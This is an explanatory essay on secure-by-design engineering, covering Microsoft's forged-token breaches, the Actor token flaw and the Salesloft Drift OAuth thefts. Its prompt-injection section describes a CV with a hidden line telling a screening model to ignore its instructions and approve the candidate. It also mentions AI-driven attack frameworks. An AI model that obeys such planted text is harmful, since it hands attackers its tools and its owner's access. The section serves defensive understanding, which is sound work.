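# Secure-by-design development of AI systems, developer tools and cloud platforms

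## What secure by design means and why these systems are attacked

Secure by design is an approach to making software and computing services in which the maker assumes from the start that people will attack the product, builds it so that its structure limits what an attacker can do, and is accountable for the result. The usual alternative is to ship the product, wait for someone to discover a flaw, then publish a correction (a patch) and leave customers to install it. Secure by default is a narrower idea, meaning that the product reaches the customer with its protections already on, at no extra cost or effort. For example, a router that is secure by default arrives with its own unique password, rather than with the password "admin" and a leaflet advising the owner to change it.

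Engineers worked out both ideas decades ago, for shared mainframes and later for Windows. The products that now need them most are AI assistants, the tools programmers use to write and publish code, the services that check people's identity online, and business software that runs on its maker's computers. Many people and companies have given these products access to act for them, so an attacker who gets into one also gets some of that access.

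### Terms

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can send input to it or take something from it, including login pages and forgotten test servers. A trust boundary is a line across which the software must check data or requests before relying on them. The most familiar one is between a website and a stranger's browser. Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. Blast radius is how much an attacker can reach after compromising one component or credential.

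The July 2020 Twitter breach shows how the last two connect. Attackers used deception to gain access to the company's internal administrative tools and hijacked more than 130 prominent accounts for a Bitcoin scam. In *The day after the zero-days*, the security engineer Provos (2026) attributes the damage to the tools' scope, since they could access any user's record. If each support account had been limited to records attached to an open support ticket, the same deception would have gained the attackers very little.

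An access token is a piece of data that a program presents to prove what it may do. Tokens let a phone fetch new email all day without asking for the password again. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, just as anyone who finds a lost hotel key card can open the room until the front desk cancels the card.

OAuth is the common standard for letting one application act on data held in another. A user or administrator gives this permission, called an OAuth grant, and it works through tokens. For example, someone makes a grant by clicking "Allow" when a scheduling app requests access to a work calendar. *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), written by the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorganChase, describes a similar case, in which an AI calendar service has read-only access to corporate email. The service is convenient while it works properly, but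 an attacker who breaks into it can reach confidential correspondence without anyone's email password.

A tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared cloud service. For example, two rival law firms may keep their files on the same machines, separated only by the provider's software.

A build pipeline, or CI/CD system, automatically tests, packages and publishes software. When the developer of a weather app corrects a spelling mistake, the pipeline publishes a new version that a million phones may install overnight. Anyone who can tamper with the pipeline can reach the same phones. A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and from what source a software package was built. The record can be accurate even if the package is unsafe.

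A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits code and runs commands on a developer's machine or in a build pipeline. It usually runs with the developer's access.

### From design principles to a maker's duty

Most of the principles behind secure by design appear in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial from the time when many people shared one computer. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises against many general-purpose systems had all succeeded, and that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They attributed part of the difficulty to the goal of preventing all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it would mean showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. Instead of a proof, they offered eight principles that tend to make flaws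 fewer and less serious.

Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include least privilege, which they valued because it limits the damage from an error and shortens the list of programs to audit after a misuse. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless a rule specifically permits it. They reasoned that this makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas an error in a rule that denies access tends to let someone in, which ordinary use may never reveal.

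Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the person's authority may have changed since. A long-lived access token is close to being such a remembered result. Separation of privilege requires two keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single theft or deception is enough. Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that all users share and depend on, and a cloud service with thousands of tenants does nearly the opposite. The remaining three are economy of mechanism (a small, simple design that people can inspect), open design (no reliance on keeping the design secret) and psychological acceptability (protection easy enough that people use it correctly without thinking).

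Saltzer and Schroeder regarded their eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and the industry adopted them unevenly. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Smith found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

Microsoft was probably the first large company to turn such ideas into a compulsory routine for ordinary commercial software. It did so because attacks on its products were eroding customers' trust. In 2002 Bill Gates told all full-time staff in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing" was the highest priority. That February, the whole Windows division halted its normal work, according to Windows Central's *From a Bill Gates memo to an industry practice*. The emergency effort grew into the Security Development Lifecycle, which the company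 launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*.

Lipner and Howard (2005) describe Microsoft's process in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. At the design stage, a team builds a threat model that lists the assets the software has to protect, the interfaces through which someone could reach those assets, the likely harms and a countermeasure for each. During coding, automated tools scan for known kinds of error and feed the program malformed input to see what breaks. Before release, a security team independent of the developers does a final review. Microsoft was making this process mandatory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to a network. Lipner and Howard also distinguish secure by design from secure by default. They argue that because flaws will survive any process, rarely used features should ship switched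 off and the rest should run with the least privilege that works.

Lipner and Howard's best single result concerns the web server in Windows Server 2003. Microsoft issued one security bulletin for it in two years, and that flaw was in a component that was off unless a customer installed it. They thought it premature to draw firm conclusions from such small samples. The counts were also Microsoft's own, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how hard attackers were trying in each period. Still, the result is what one would expect if defaults matter, since most customers were not exposed to the flaw.

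A company imposed the Lifecycle on itself, but governments began to expect such discipline of every maker with *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Nine other agencies signed the original April version, including the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and Australia, and CISA announced eight more signatories with an update that October. CISA (2023) quoted with approval the US government's new national strategy, which said that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks".

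The agencies set out three principles. Makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes, be transparent and accountable about flaws, and put senior executives in charge of security. In practice, administrators should have to opt out of multi-factor login (a password plus a second proof of identity), where previously they had to opt in. Activity logs good enough to investigate a break-in should come at no extra charge. The agencies also wanted to replace the "hardening guide", a manual of settings that the customer must tighten, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risks of relaxing each safe default.

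The October edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* extended the principles to makers of AI systems. When makers explained a breach by saying the customer had not turned on a particular feature, the agencies wanted them to say whether that feature would have stopped the attack and, if so, to consider turning it on by default at no extra charge. The agencies acknowledged that well-designed products would still have vulnerabilities, that development might cost more and that small makers might struggle. The guidance is not binding. CISA later sought voluntary pledges from makers, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts comparable duties into law.

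### The argument

Applied to AI systems, developer tools and cloud platforms, the case for secure by design runs roughly as follows.

1. These components hold credentials for, or authority over, many other systems.
2. Attackers will find them, and will find flaws in them.
3. Customers can neither see nor repair the structure of what they have bought or rented.
4. So the maker has to build the protection in.

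Opet's letter is good evidence on the concentration of authority because it comes from a buyer with a great many suppliers. Companies used to run software in their own differing environments, which kept any one breach small. Now vendors often sell software only as a hosted service, and a break-in at one large provider spreads at once to its customers. Opet reports that JPMorganChase's suppliers had a number of incidents in three years and that the bank had to cut some of them off. The letter gives no figures, and a bank has an obvious interest in moving security costs onto its suppliers, but the point about concentration doesn't depend on the figures or the bank's motives.

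It was always reasonable to assume that attackers will find a system's flaws, and by 2026 this was hard to doubt. In 1998 Provos wrote networking code for OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review. The code contained an error that let an outsider crash the machine, and nobody noticed it for twenty-seven years. Anthropic's Mythos model found it in April 2026, and Provos then found it again with other models, including one whose weights anyone can download. Such an audit costs from tens of dollars to the low hundreds.

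Attackers have automated the later steps too. An agentic offensive framework is software that lets AI models plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion with little human direction. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents involving such software at US government bodies and critical infrastructure operators. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that some intruders using one such framework went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. CISA assesses that the frameworks add speed and scale but leave the techniques unchanged. The added speed and scale still matter because much weak software had survived only because no skilled person had got round to attacking it.

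The claim about customers is the most disputable. It holds for hosted services, whose code customers never see, and even more for the supplier's own suppliers, whom customers may not be able to identify. It is literally false for open-source software, which anyone may read and change, but few users have the staff to do so. CISA and its partners made a similar point about settings, noting that hardening guides are often hard to find and tend to assume expertise that small organisations lack. Millions of customers then each have to change settings that the maker could have secured for all of them.

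Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the maker is best placed to change the structure. They don't show whether the change is worth making or how much responsibility the customer still has. The two main rival views start from these two questions.

### Two rival views

One view is that whoever operates a system is responsible for deploying it safely. In cloud computing, this view takes the form of the "shared responsibility model", in which the provider secures certain layers and the customer secures the rest, including its own accounts and settings. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Only a hospital knows which of its staff are doctors and which are schedulers, so only the hospital can decide who may open a patient's record. If a maker locked everything down, nobody could use the product. A tool meant for a closed laboratory network also need not withstand attacks from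 the open internet.

CISA relies on this view more than its 2023 guidance might suggest. In its November 2026 advice on AI-driven attacks, the agency urges the organisations under attack to take systems off the internet, patch promptly and apply least privilege. Provos also supports secure by design only in part. He wants systems to be protected by their structure where they now depend on patching, yet operators install the three controls he puts first: physical login keys, a block on unapproved outbound traffic and a list of the only programs allowed to run. By his analysis of public breach disclosures, these controls would have impeded about 65 per cent of the incidents.

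The other view accepts that the maker is responsible but holds that finding and fixing flaws quickly is cheaper than redesign. Its most confident statement is Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, when the company released a version of the Firefox browser that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an AI model. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw while defenders had to cover everything, and that cheap discovery removes this advantage. It says it cannot stop to rewrite decades of old code in a safer programming language, which would remove only some classes of error. Mozilla concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

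Firefox is a favourable case for this view. It already runs each website in its own sealed-off process, so Mozilla is patching a product that already has a good deal of protective structure. Alex Gaynor, a security engineer at Anthropic, also disputes the arithmetic. Gaynor's *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* describes an old web application in which every database query was open to SQL injection, an attack where text typed into a form ends up running as a database command. The team wrote a single function that kept commands and user input apart, moved every query over to it instead of reviewing each one, and set an automatic check to reject any other method. Thousands of vulnerabilities disappeared in a week or two and did not come back. This is one engineer's anecdote about an unusually uniform codebase, but it shows that redesign sometimes takes less work than fixing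 flaws one at a time.

Another problem is the delay between a patch's release and its installation, which Provos considers decisive. Hosted services largely avoid this delay because the provider installs the fix once for everybody. But they can still fail without any coding error for a scanner to find, as when a valid token grants far too much access.

Grossman (2026), in *AI Security will be Bolted On*, defends later fixes on different grounds. He argues that nobody foresaw SQL injection when databases were new, and that even a disciplined designer cannot guard against an attack that does not yet exist. His company markets a scanning product, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but his history is right. For AI, he recommends finding the places where a system can act or reach sensitive data and constraining them "aggressively", which limits the blast radius. Saltzer and Schroeder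 gave roughly the same advice to people who also could not foresee the attacks.

The breaches of Microsoft's identity platform, the package registries and the AI computing framework Ray are test cases for both views. For each breach, the questions are whether the operator had a setting that would have prevented the damage and whether a faster patch would have prevented it.

### Instructions and data in one channel

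AI components add a problem that neither operators nor patches handle well. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI model reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter's software that asks a language model to score each CV against the job requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may act on that line as a command, even though the CV was supplied as data.

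David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 because experienced security staff kept assuming that they had seen this problem before. It does resemble SQL injection, but the resemblance is misleading. A database treats commands and stored values as different things, so a programmer can send them separately, as Gaynor's team did, and the database will never run a value as a command. A language model has no such distinction. The developer's instructions and the stranger's CV reach it as one run of text, and the model predicts the next fragment from all of it. Developers can mark the untrusted part, train the model to give it less weight or filter out suspicious phrases. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but none of them creates a trust boundary in the model. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever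 fix the problem completely.

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it has high privileges and an outsider with low privileges can misdirect it. They can usually fix this in conventional software, but David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the confusion. If a model can call tools, the designer should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of those tools, and should limit them with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgement. He endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger would be allowed to do.

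Least privilege applies here too, but it makes an AI assistant less useful, because much of the assistant's appeal is that it reads whatever arrives and acts on it with its owner's access. A coding agent, for example, may read a bug report that anyone on the internet can file.

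## Microsoft's identity platform and forged access tokens

An identity platform establishes who someone is and issues a token as proof for other software. That software can check the token with ordinary code, so an identity platform can have the firm trust boundary that a language model lacks. Microsoft's platform for organisations is Entra ID, formerly called Azure Active Directory. A separate, older system handles consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com addresses. The checks are well understood, but in 2023 and again in 2025 one of Microsoft's own services turned out to have omitted one.

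### How a service checks a token

Suppose an employee opens the company's webmail.

1. The mail service sends the browser to Entra ID.
2. Entra ID checks the password and a second proof of identity. It also applies the employer's own rules, such as a ban on unmanaged laptops, which Microsoft calls Conditional Access.
3. Entra ID writes a short record of who the employee is, which tenant the account belongs to, which service the record is for and when it expires.
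4. Entra ID signs the record with a private key. The signature is a calculation over the whole text, so changing a single character makes it invalid. The signed record is the access token.
5. The browser presents the token to the mail service, which checks it and opens the mailbox.

The mail service has only the public key that matches the private key. Microsoft publishes this public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. The service does not need to consult Entra ID again on every click, which saves time and keeps mail working through a brief outage. But anyone who obtains the private key can write tokens for any user, and the mail service cannot detect that Entra ID never issued them.

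| Check | What the service confirms | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | One of the platform's keys signed exactly this text | Anyone can write a token |
| Issuer | The token comes from the right identity system, under a key that system may use | A key for personal accounts opens business ones |
| Tenant | The token belongs to the customer whose data it requests | One customer reaches another's data |
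| Audience | The token names this service | A breached calendar app reuses its users' tokens to read their mail |
| Expiry | The token is still in date | An old token works for ever |

A valid signature shows only that the text came from someone with the key. The other checks determine what the token can be used for. A developer can forget one of these checks without noticing, because genuine tokens work even if the service skips a check. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about silent errors of this kind. None of the five checks helps when an attacker steals a genuine token, as happened with OAuth tokens in the Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches.

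### The stolen signing key of 2023

In May and June 2023, intruders used forged Microsoft access tokens to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents. The group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before the Secretary of State was due to visit Beijing.

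The group had a private key that Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Entra ID already replaced its keys automatically, but staff still had to replace keys by hand in the consumer system, which was more than twenty years old. After a manual replacement contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys. It also had no alarm to warn staff about old keys, so the key was still valid seven years after Microsoft created it.

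A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also gave access to business mail. In September 2018 the company began publishing its consumer and business public keys in one list for applications that served both kinds of account. It updated the documentation to say which keys were valid for which accounts, but did not update the software library that helped developers check signatures. When the business mail system switched to the combined list in 2022, its developers assumed that the library did all the checking. The library confirmed that a Microsoft key had signed each token, but nothing checked whether that key was for consumer or business accounts.

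As a result, according to the Board, the intruders could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted business email. The key would also have worked on other applications that trusted it, including some from other companies. Microsoft believes the group chose to target only email to lower the risk of detection. If the issuer check had been in place, the theft would still have exposed personal mailboxes, but not those of the State and Commerce departments.

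The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 16 June the department's analysts saw several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule they had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes. The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Few if any other victims had bought that licence, and the Commerce Department had not. Microsoft switched the log on for Commerce after the attack but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. The Board called for an end to extra charges for security logs, as CISA and its partners had in 2023.

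The State Department's log was the closest thing in this case to a useful customer setting. It exposed the break-in but could not have prevented it, because the missing check was in Microsoft's service. Faster patching would not have helped either, since Microsoft learned of the flaw from the attack. Once Microsoft knew, central repair worked well. Microsoft cancelled the key in late June and almost immediately saw the group go back to phishing the same mailboxes.

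#### What Microsoft could not establish

Microsoft never found out how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it and that an adversary had broken the encryption with a quantum computer. In September 2023 the company published an apparent explanation. According to that explanation, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory that mistakenly contained the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network for debugging, and the group reached it through an engineer's account.

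The engineer's account was compromised. The engineer worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft gave them corporate credentials. Microsoft believes the group had already broken into the engineer's device before the purchase. But Microsoft had not found any snapshot containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that its published explanation was wrong, but corrected it publicly only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key leaked through an operational error, but it has no direct evidence of this.

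The Board considered the error in Microsoft's account serious, and its reasoning is convincing. A company that does not know how it lost a key cannot know whether it has fixed the weakness that allowed the loss. Customers who had read the September account believed Microsoft had found the cause and judged their own risk on that basis. It is also still unknown whether the group took other keys or sensitive data.

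#### The Board's findings

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul, given that more than a billion customers depended on the company. It also thought the company had drifted from the priorities in Gates's 2002 memo. It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a reform plan with dates, and that Microsoft consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

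The Board's comparison of Microsoft with its competitors is better evidence that the breach was preventable than a judgement made in hindsight. Several competitors had redesigned their systems after Operation Aurora, the 2009 attacks on Google and more than two dozen other companies. Where it can, Google records credentials in a database when it issues them, so a forged one has no matching entry. Amazon Web Services gives each customer's users their own keys, and each signed request authorises only one specific action. Oracle requires a separate key pair for every tenant. The Board took these descriptions from the companies, but they suggest that safer designs were practical at this scale.

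The Board drew up a list of designs from such practices, including:

- automatic and frequent replacement of keys, for example every month, so that a stolen key soon stops working;
- separate keys for separate customers, which reduces the blast radius of one theft;
- a database of issued tokens, called stateful validation;
- bound tokens, which work only for a particular request or session and so are of little use to a thief;
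- one library that every service uses to check tokens;
- isolated storage for keys.

The Board judged that each item on its full list would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 attack. It acknowledged that stateful validation cannot cover other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's login, so those services still depend on correct checks of the token itself.

### Actor tokens and the missing tenant check

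Dirk-jan Mollema, an outside researcher, found the second failure, which did not require a stolen key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes how he came across Actor tokens in July 2025 while preparing conference talks on how organisations connect their own mail servers to Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's services use these undocumented credentials to communicate with one another.

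Actor tokens let Exchange act in other services on a user's behalf. When someone creates a group through the mail system, for example, Exchange has to record the group in the company's directory for that person. It obtains a signed Actor token and places it inside a second token that names the user. Because the second token is unsigned, Exchange can put any user's name in it and act as that person in the service it is calling. Customers could also obtain Actor tokens, because they could add their own credentials to Exchange's identity in their tenant.

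Each Actor token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it in that time. Microsoft's systems did not log when they issued one or when a service wrote a user's name into the second token. The tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, so a company's rule that administrators could log in only from approved laptops gave no protection against them. Mollema thinks the design "never should have existed". But Microsoft had built the tokens to work this way, and the design by itself exposed only the tenant that had obtained the token.

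The bug was in Azure AD Graph, an old interface through which programs read and change an organisation's directory. Mollema took an Actor token from one test tenant and put another test tenant's identifier in the unsigned part, expecting the interface to reject it. Instead, the interface returned an error that the user did not exist, which meant it had accepted the token and looked for the user without comparing the two tenants. When Mollema supplied the ID number of a user in the second tenant, the interface returned the data.

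An attacker would also have needed the target's tenant identifier, which is public, and a valid user number. Microsoft had assigned these numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that guessing one would take minutes to hours. Guest accounts offered a quicker way. When a company invites an outsider into its tenant, it stores the guest's user number from their home tenant, so each compromised tenant would have supplied the numbers needed to break into several more. Mollema estimated that an attacker could have gathered, within minutes, the information needed to break into most of the world's tenants, but tested the steps only on tenants set up for research.

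The attacker could then have impersonated a Global Admin, the administrator with the most authority in a tenant, and taken over the organisation's email, files and rented servers. No setting would have protected customers. MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of the flaw (CVE-2025-55241), rates its severity at 10.0, the highest possible score.

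Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, the day he discovered it. Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that the flaw was resolved. On 6 August it also stopped customers from using credentials they had added themselves to obtain Actor tokens for the old interface. Microsoft issued the public record of the flaw on 4 September, and Mollema published the details on 17 September.

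Microsoft's national clouds, the separate installations it runs for some governments, may have been an exception. Mollema had no access to one, but thought an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed there because national clouds sign tokens with their own keys. If so, separate keys would have limited the damage even though the interface did not check the tenant. That supports the Board's argument for dividing keys among customers, although this works only if each service looks up the key that belongs to the data requested.

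### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its redesign, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, after the email intrusion and before the Board reported. By November 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 35,000 full-time engineers. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credited the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with "significant effort" to clear away outdated technology. The initiative covers networks, software development and other areas, and four of its changes directly concern forged tokens.

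In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved the signing keys for both Entra ID and consumer accounts into hardware security modules, with automatic key replacement. These tamper-resistant devices make signatures without releasing the key. By April 2025 Microsoft had also moved the consumer signing service to machines that keep their memory encrypted while they work. By November, according to Microsoft, about 95 per cent of the machines that sign for Entra ID did the same.

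If the key did leak through a memory snapshot, these measures block that route. Microsoft still does not know how the key was stolen, so it describes them as a response to the methods it "suspects" the group used. Automatic replacement is the more reassuring change because it limits the damage however a key is stolen. A hardware module signs what the signing service sends it, so an intruder who controlled that service could still obtain forged tokens, but only until they lost access.

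The second change is a shared library that performs the complete set of checks. It corrects the mistake that the mail developers made in 2022, when they relied on a library that performed only some of them. Gaynor's team used the same method against SQL injection. The shared library checked just over 73 per cent of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's applications in September 2024, according to TechTarget, and the share has risen since.

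Microsoft is also retiring old systems and the broad permissions that came with them. *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (Kannan, 2025) describes arrangements that let one application read content held by another while posing as any user, with no proof that the user was involved. Actor tokens have the same weakness. Kannan, a deputy security chief at Microsoft, reported that more than 200 engineers had dealt with over 1,000 such arrangements, partly by withdrawing the old login protocols that allowed them. An application that needs access to a few document sites now gets permission for only those sites. The article appeared on 8 July 2025, six days before Mollema's report.

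The last change combines stateful validation with finer division of the signing keys. The Board had recommended both. Microsoft has published less about these measures. In November 2025 it reported "high coverage for critical tokens" for stateful validation and said it had divided "many key types", but it gave no percentages.

The table gives the initiative's clearest measurements, all of which are Microsoft's own.

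| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's applications that the shared library checks | over 73% | 90% | over 94% | no new figure |
| Credentials isolated so that they cannot cross between tenants or environments | no figure | about 94% | about 98% | 98.7% |
| Migration from the old Azure management system | no figure | over 88% | over 98% | no new figure |
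| Programme to reduce high-privilege access | no figure | no figure | 78% complete | no new figure |
| Phishing-resistant login at Microsoft | no figure | 92% of staff accounts | 99.6% of staff and devices | 99.97% of user and device pairs |

The July 2026 figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), which also reports that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications but does not update the numbers for signing keys or the shared library. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three of the initiative's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) listed 28 objectives, with five nearly complete and twelve well advanced. If the total was still 28 in July 2026, about ten objectives had made less progress.

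The trend is clearly upward, but Microsoft chose the measures and reported the results. The Board had wanted more than self-reporting and recommended that CISA check every year which protections the large cloud providers had in place and publish its findings, including any provider's refusal to answer.

The library figure also has a weakness as a measure of safety, because it counts tokens and an attacker needs only one service that checks them badly. A busy mail system can raise the percentage considerably even though a neglected interface that handles few tokens may still expose every tenant, as Azure AD Graph did. The figure was 90 per cent three months before Mollema's discovery. Microsoft did not report extending the measurement to the consumer account system, where the 2023 key had come from, until its November 2025 update.

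### How far the 2025 flaw counts against the redesign

Paul Robichaux, writing for Practical 365, makes the main criticism, which is that the Actor token flaw was still there some twenty months into an initiative meant to find such problems, and that an outsider found it by accident. He says that in 2018 Microsoft had officially retired the service that issued the tokens. Tom Gallagher, who leads engineering at Microsoft's security response centre, said the company had dealt with the flaw quickly and sped up work already under way to remove the old protocol. Robichaux objects that this does not explain how Microsoft missed the flaw.

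Gallagher's claim that the work was already under way is credible, because Kannan had described it in public before Mollema reported anything. The more specific criticism is that Microsoft had identified the right kind of danger and removed over a thousand examples of it, but one that exposed almost every customer was still in use. Mollema thinks the protocols may date from the earliest days of Azure and, in a statement quoted in Expert Insights' *Critical Entra ID Flaw Allowed Global Admin Impersonation Across All Tenants*, blames an old design decision more than anything recent. That is fair to Microsoft's present engineers, but the initiative was meant to find and remove old decisions.

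To its credit, Microsoft corrected the interface for every customer in three days, and nobody had to install anything. But the outcome also depended on who found the flaw. A hostile government that found it first would not have reported it, and Microsoft would have started the repair only after somebody noticed the intrusion. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* praises both sides for the quick disclosure and repair, but warns that such successes can give a vendor a false sense of security.

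The lack of known exploitation is fairly good evidence against large-scale takeovers but poor evidence against quiet reconnaissance. Microsoft says it found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Robichaux asks how it could know, given that the use of Actor tokens left no log. The objection is strong but not conclusive, because in 2023 Microsoft had internal records that its customers could not see, and it may have had some here as well. Changes to a directory usually produced audit entries, and when someone used an Actor token, these entries combined an administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service. Mollema published a search for that pattern, so customers can look for past takeovers, but they would find no trace of an attacker who only read the directory.

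Of the four changes, the hardware modules would have made no difference in 2025, since nobody stole a key. A database of issued tokens might not have helped either, because Microsoft had issued the Actor token and only the unsigned part was false. The shared library would have stopped the attack if the old interface had used it and the library had compared the tenants. Removing the old interface or the Actor tokens would have been more reliable.

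*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, attributes the incidents it examines to a combination of weak key protection, overly broad trust and insufficient checking of what tokens contain, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems*. The hardware modules deal with weak key protection. Fixing the other two causes requires Microsoft to find every service that accepts a token, including those it believes it has retired.

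After Microsoft restricted Actor tokens in August 2025, its own internal services could still use them. When Mollema published, the company had not disclosed how many of those services still did.

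## Access granted to outside applications: Salesloft Drift and Vercel

Intruders can steal genuine tokens instead of forging them. Many business applications, such as the data-transfer service Airbyte, store credentials for their customers' other systems so they can work in the background without asking anyone to log in. In August 2025 thieves used tokens held by the chatbot product Salesloft Drift to copy data from hundreds of organisations. In spring 2026 an intruder used access to a small AI company to get into the hosting platform Vercel, and then reached secrets belonging to Vercel's customers.

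### How the thieves got Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to answer visitors and pass likely buyers to the sales team. It belongs to Salesloft, which makes sales software. Many of Drift's customers connected it to Salesforce, the hosted service where they kept their customer lists, deals and support tickets. To do this, each customer granted Drift access through OAuth, and Drift stored the resulting tokens.

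Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises what the investigation firm Mandiant found:

1. Between March and June 2025 the intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where companies keep source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and searched for secrets.
2. They then entered Drift's servers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected applications.
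3. They presented those tokens to Salesforce and other services, which let them in as Drift.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025), a report by Google's threat analysts, dates the Salesforce thefts to between 8 and 18 August. By then the intruders had been active in Salesloft's systems for more than four months. CyberScoop noted in September that Salesloft had not explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account, how they moved from there to AWS, or why the tokens were stored where they were.

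The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. A Google analyst quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* said that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. Each customer had granted access separately, but Drift stored their tokens together, so one theft could expose them all.

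On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, gave no indication that anyone had already stolen tokens. Salesloft also said, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the intruders had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. It told Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

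### Secrets in the support tickets

Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruders mainly wanted credentials. The intruders copied account lists, user lists, sales records and support tickets, then searched the text for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the cloud database Snowflake. Support tickets are a likely place to find credentials because people reporting a problem tend to paste in whatever might help someone fix it.

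Cloudflare (2025), which runs network services for many websites, published a timeline of its own breach. The intruders entered its Salesforce tenant on 12 August, spent the next two days learning how it was organised and came back on the 16th to count the tickets. On the 17th they exported the text of the tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs. The company found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export.

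Each company's losses depended on what data Drift could access. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* collects victims' disclosures. The software company Dynatrace, which does not use Salesforce for support tickets, reported losing only business contact details. Another software company, Elastic, found no intrusion in its Salesforce tenant, but one mailbox connected to Drift contained a few messages with credentials that may still have worked. The companies had an incentive to describe the damage as limited in these disclosures.

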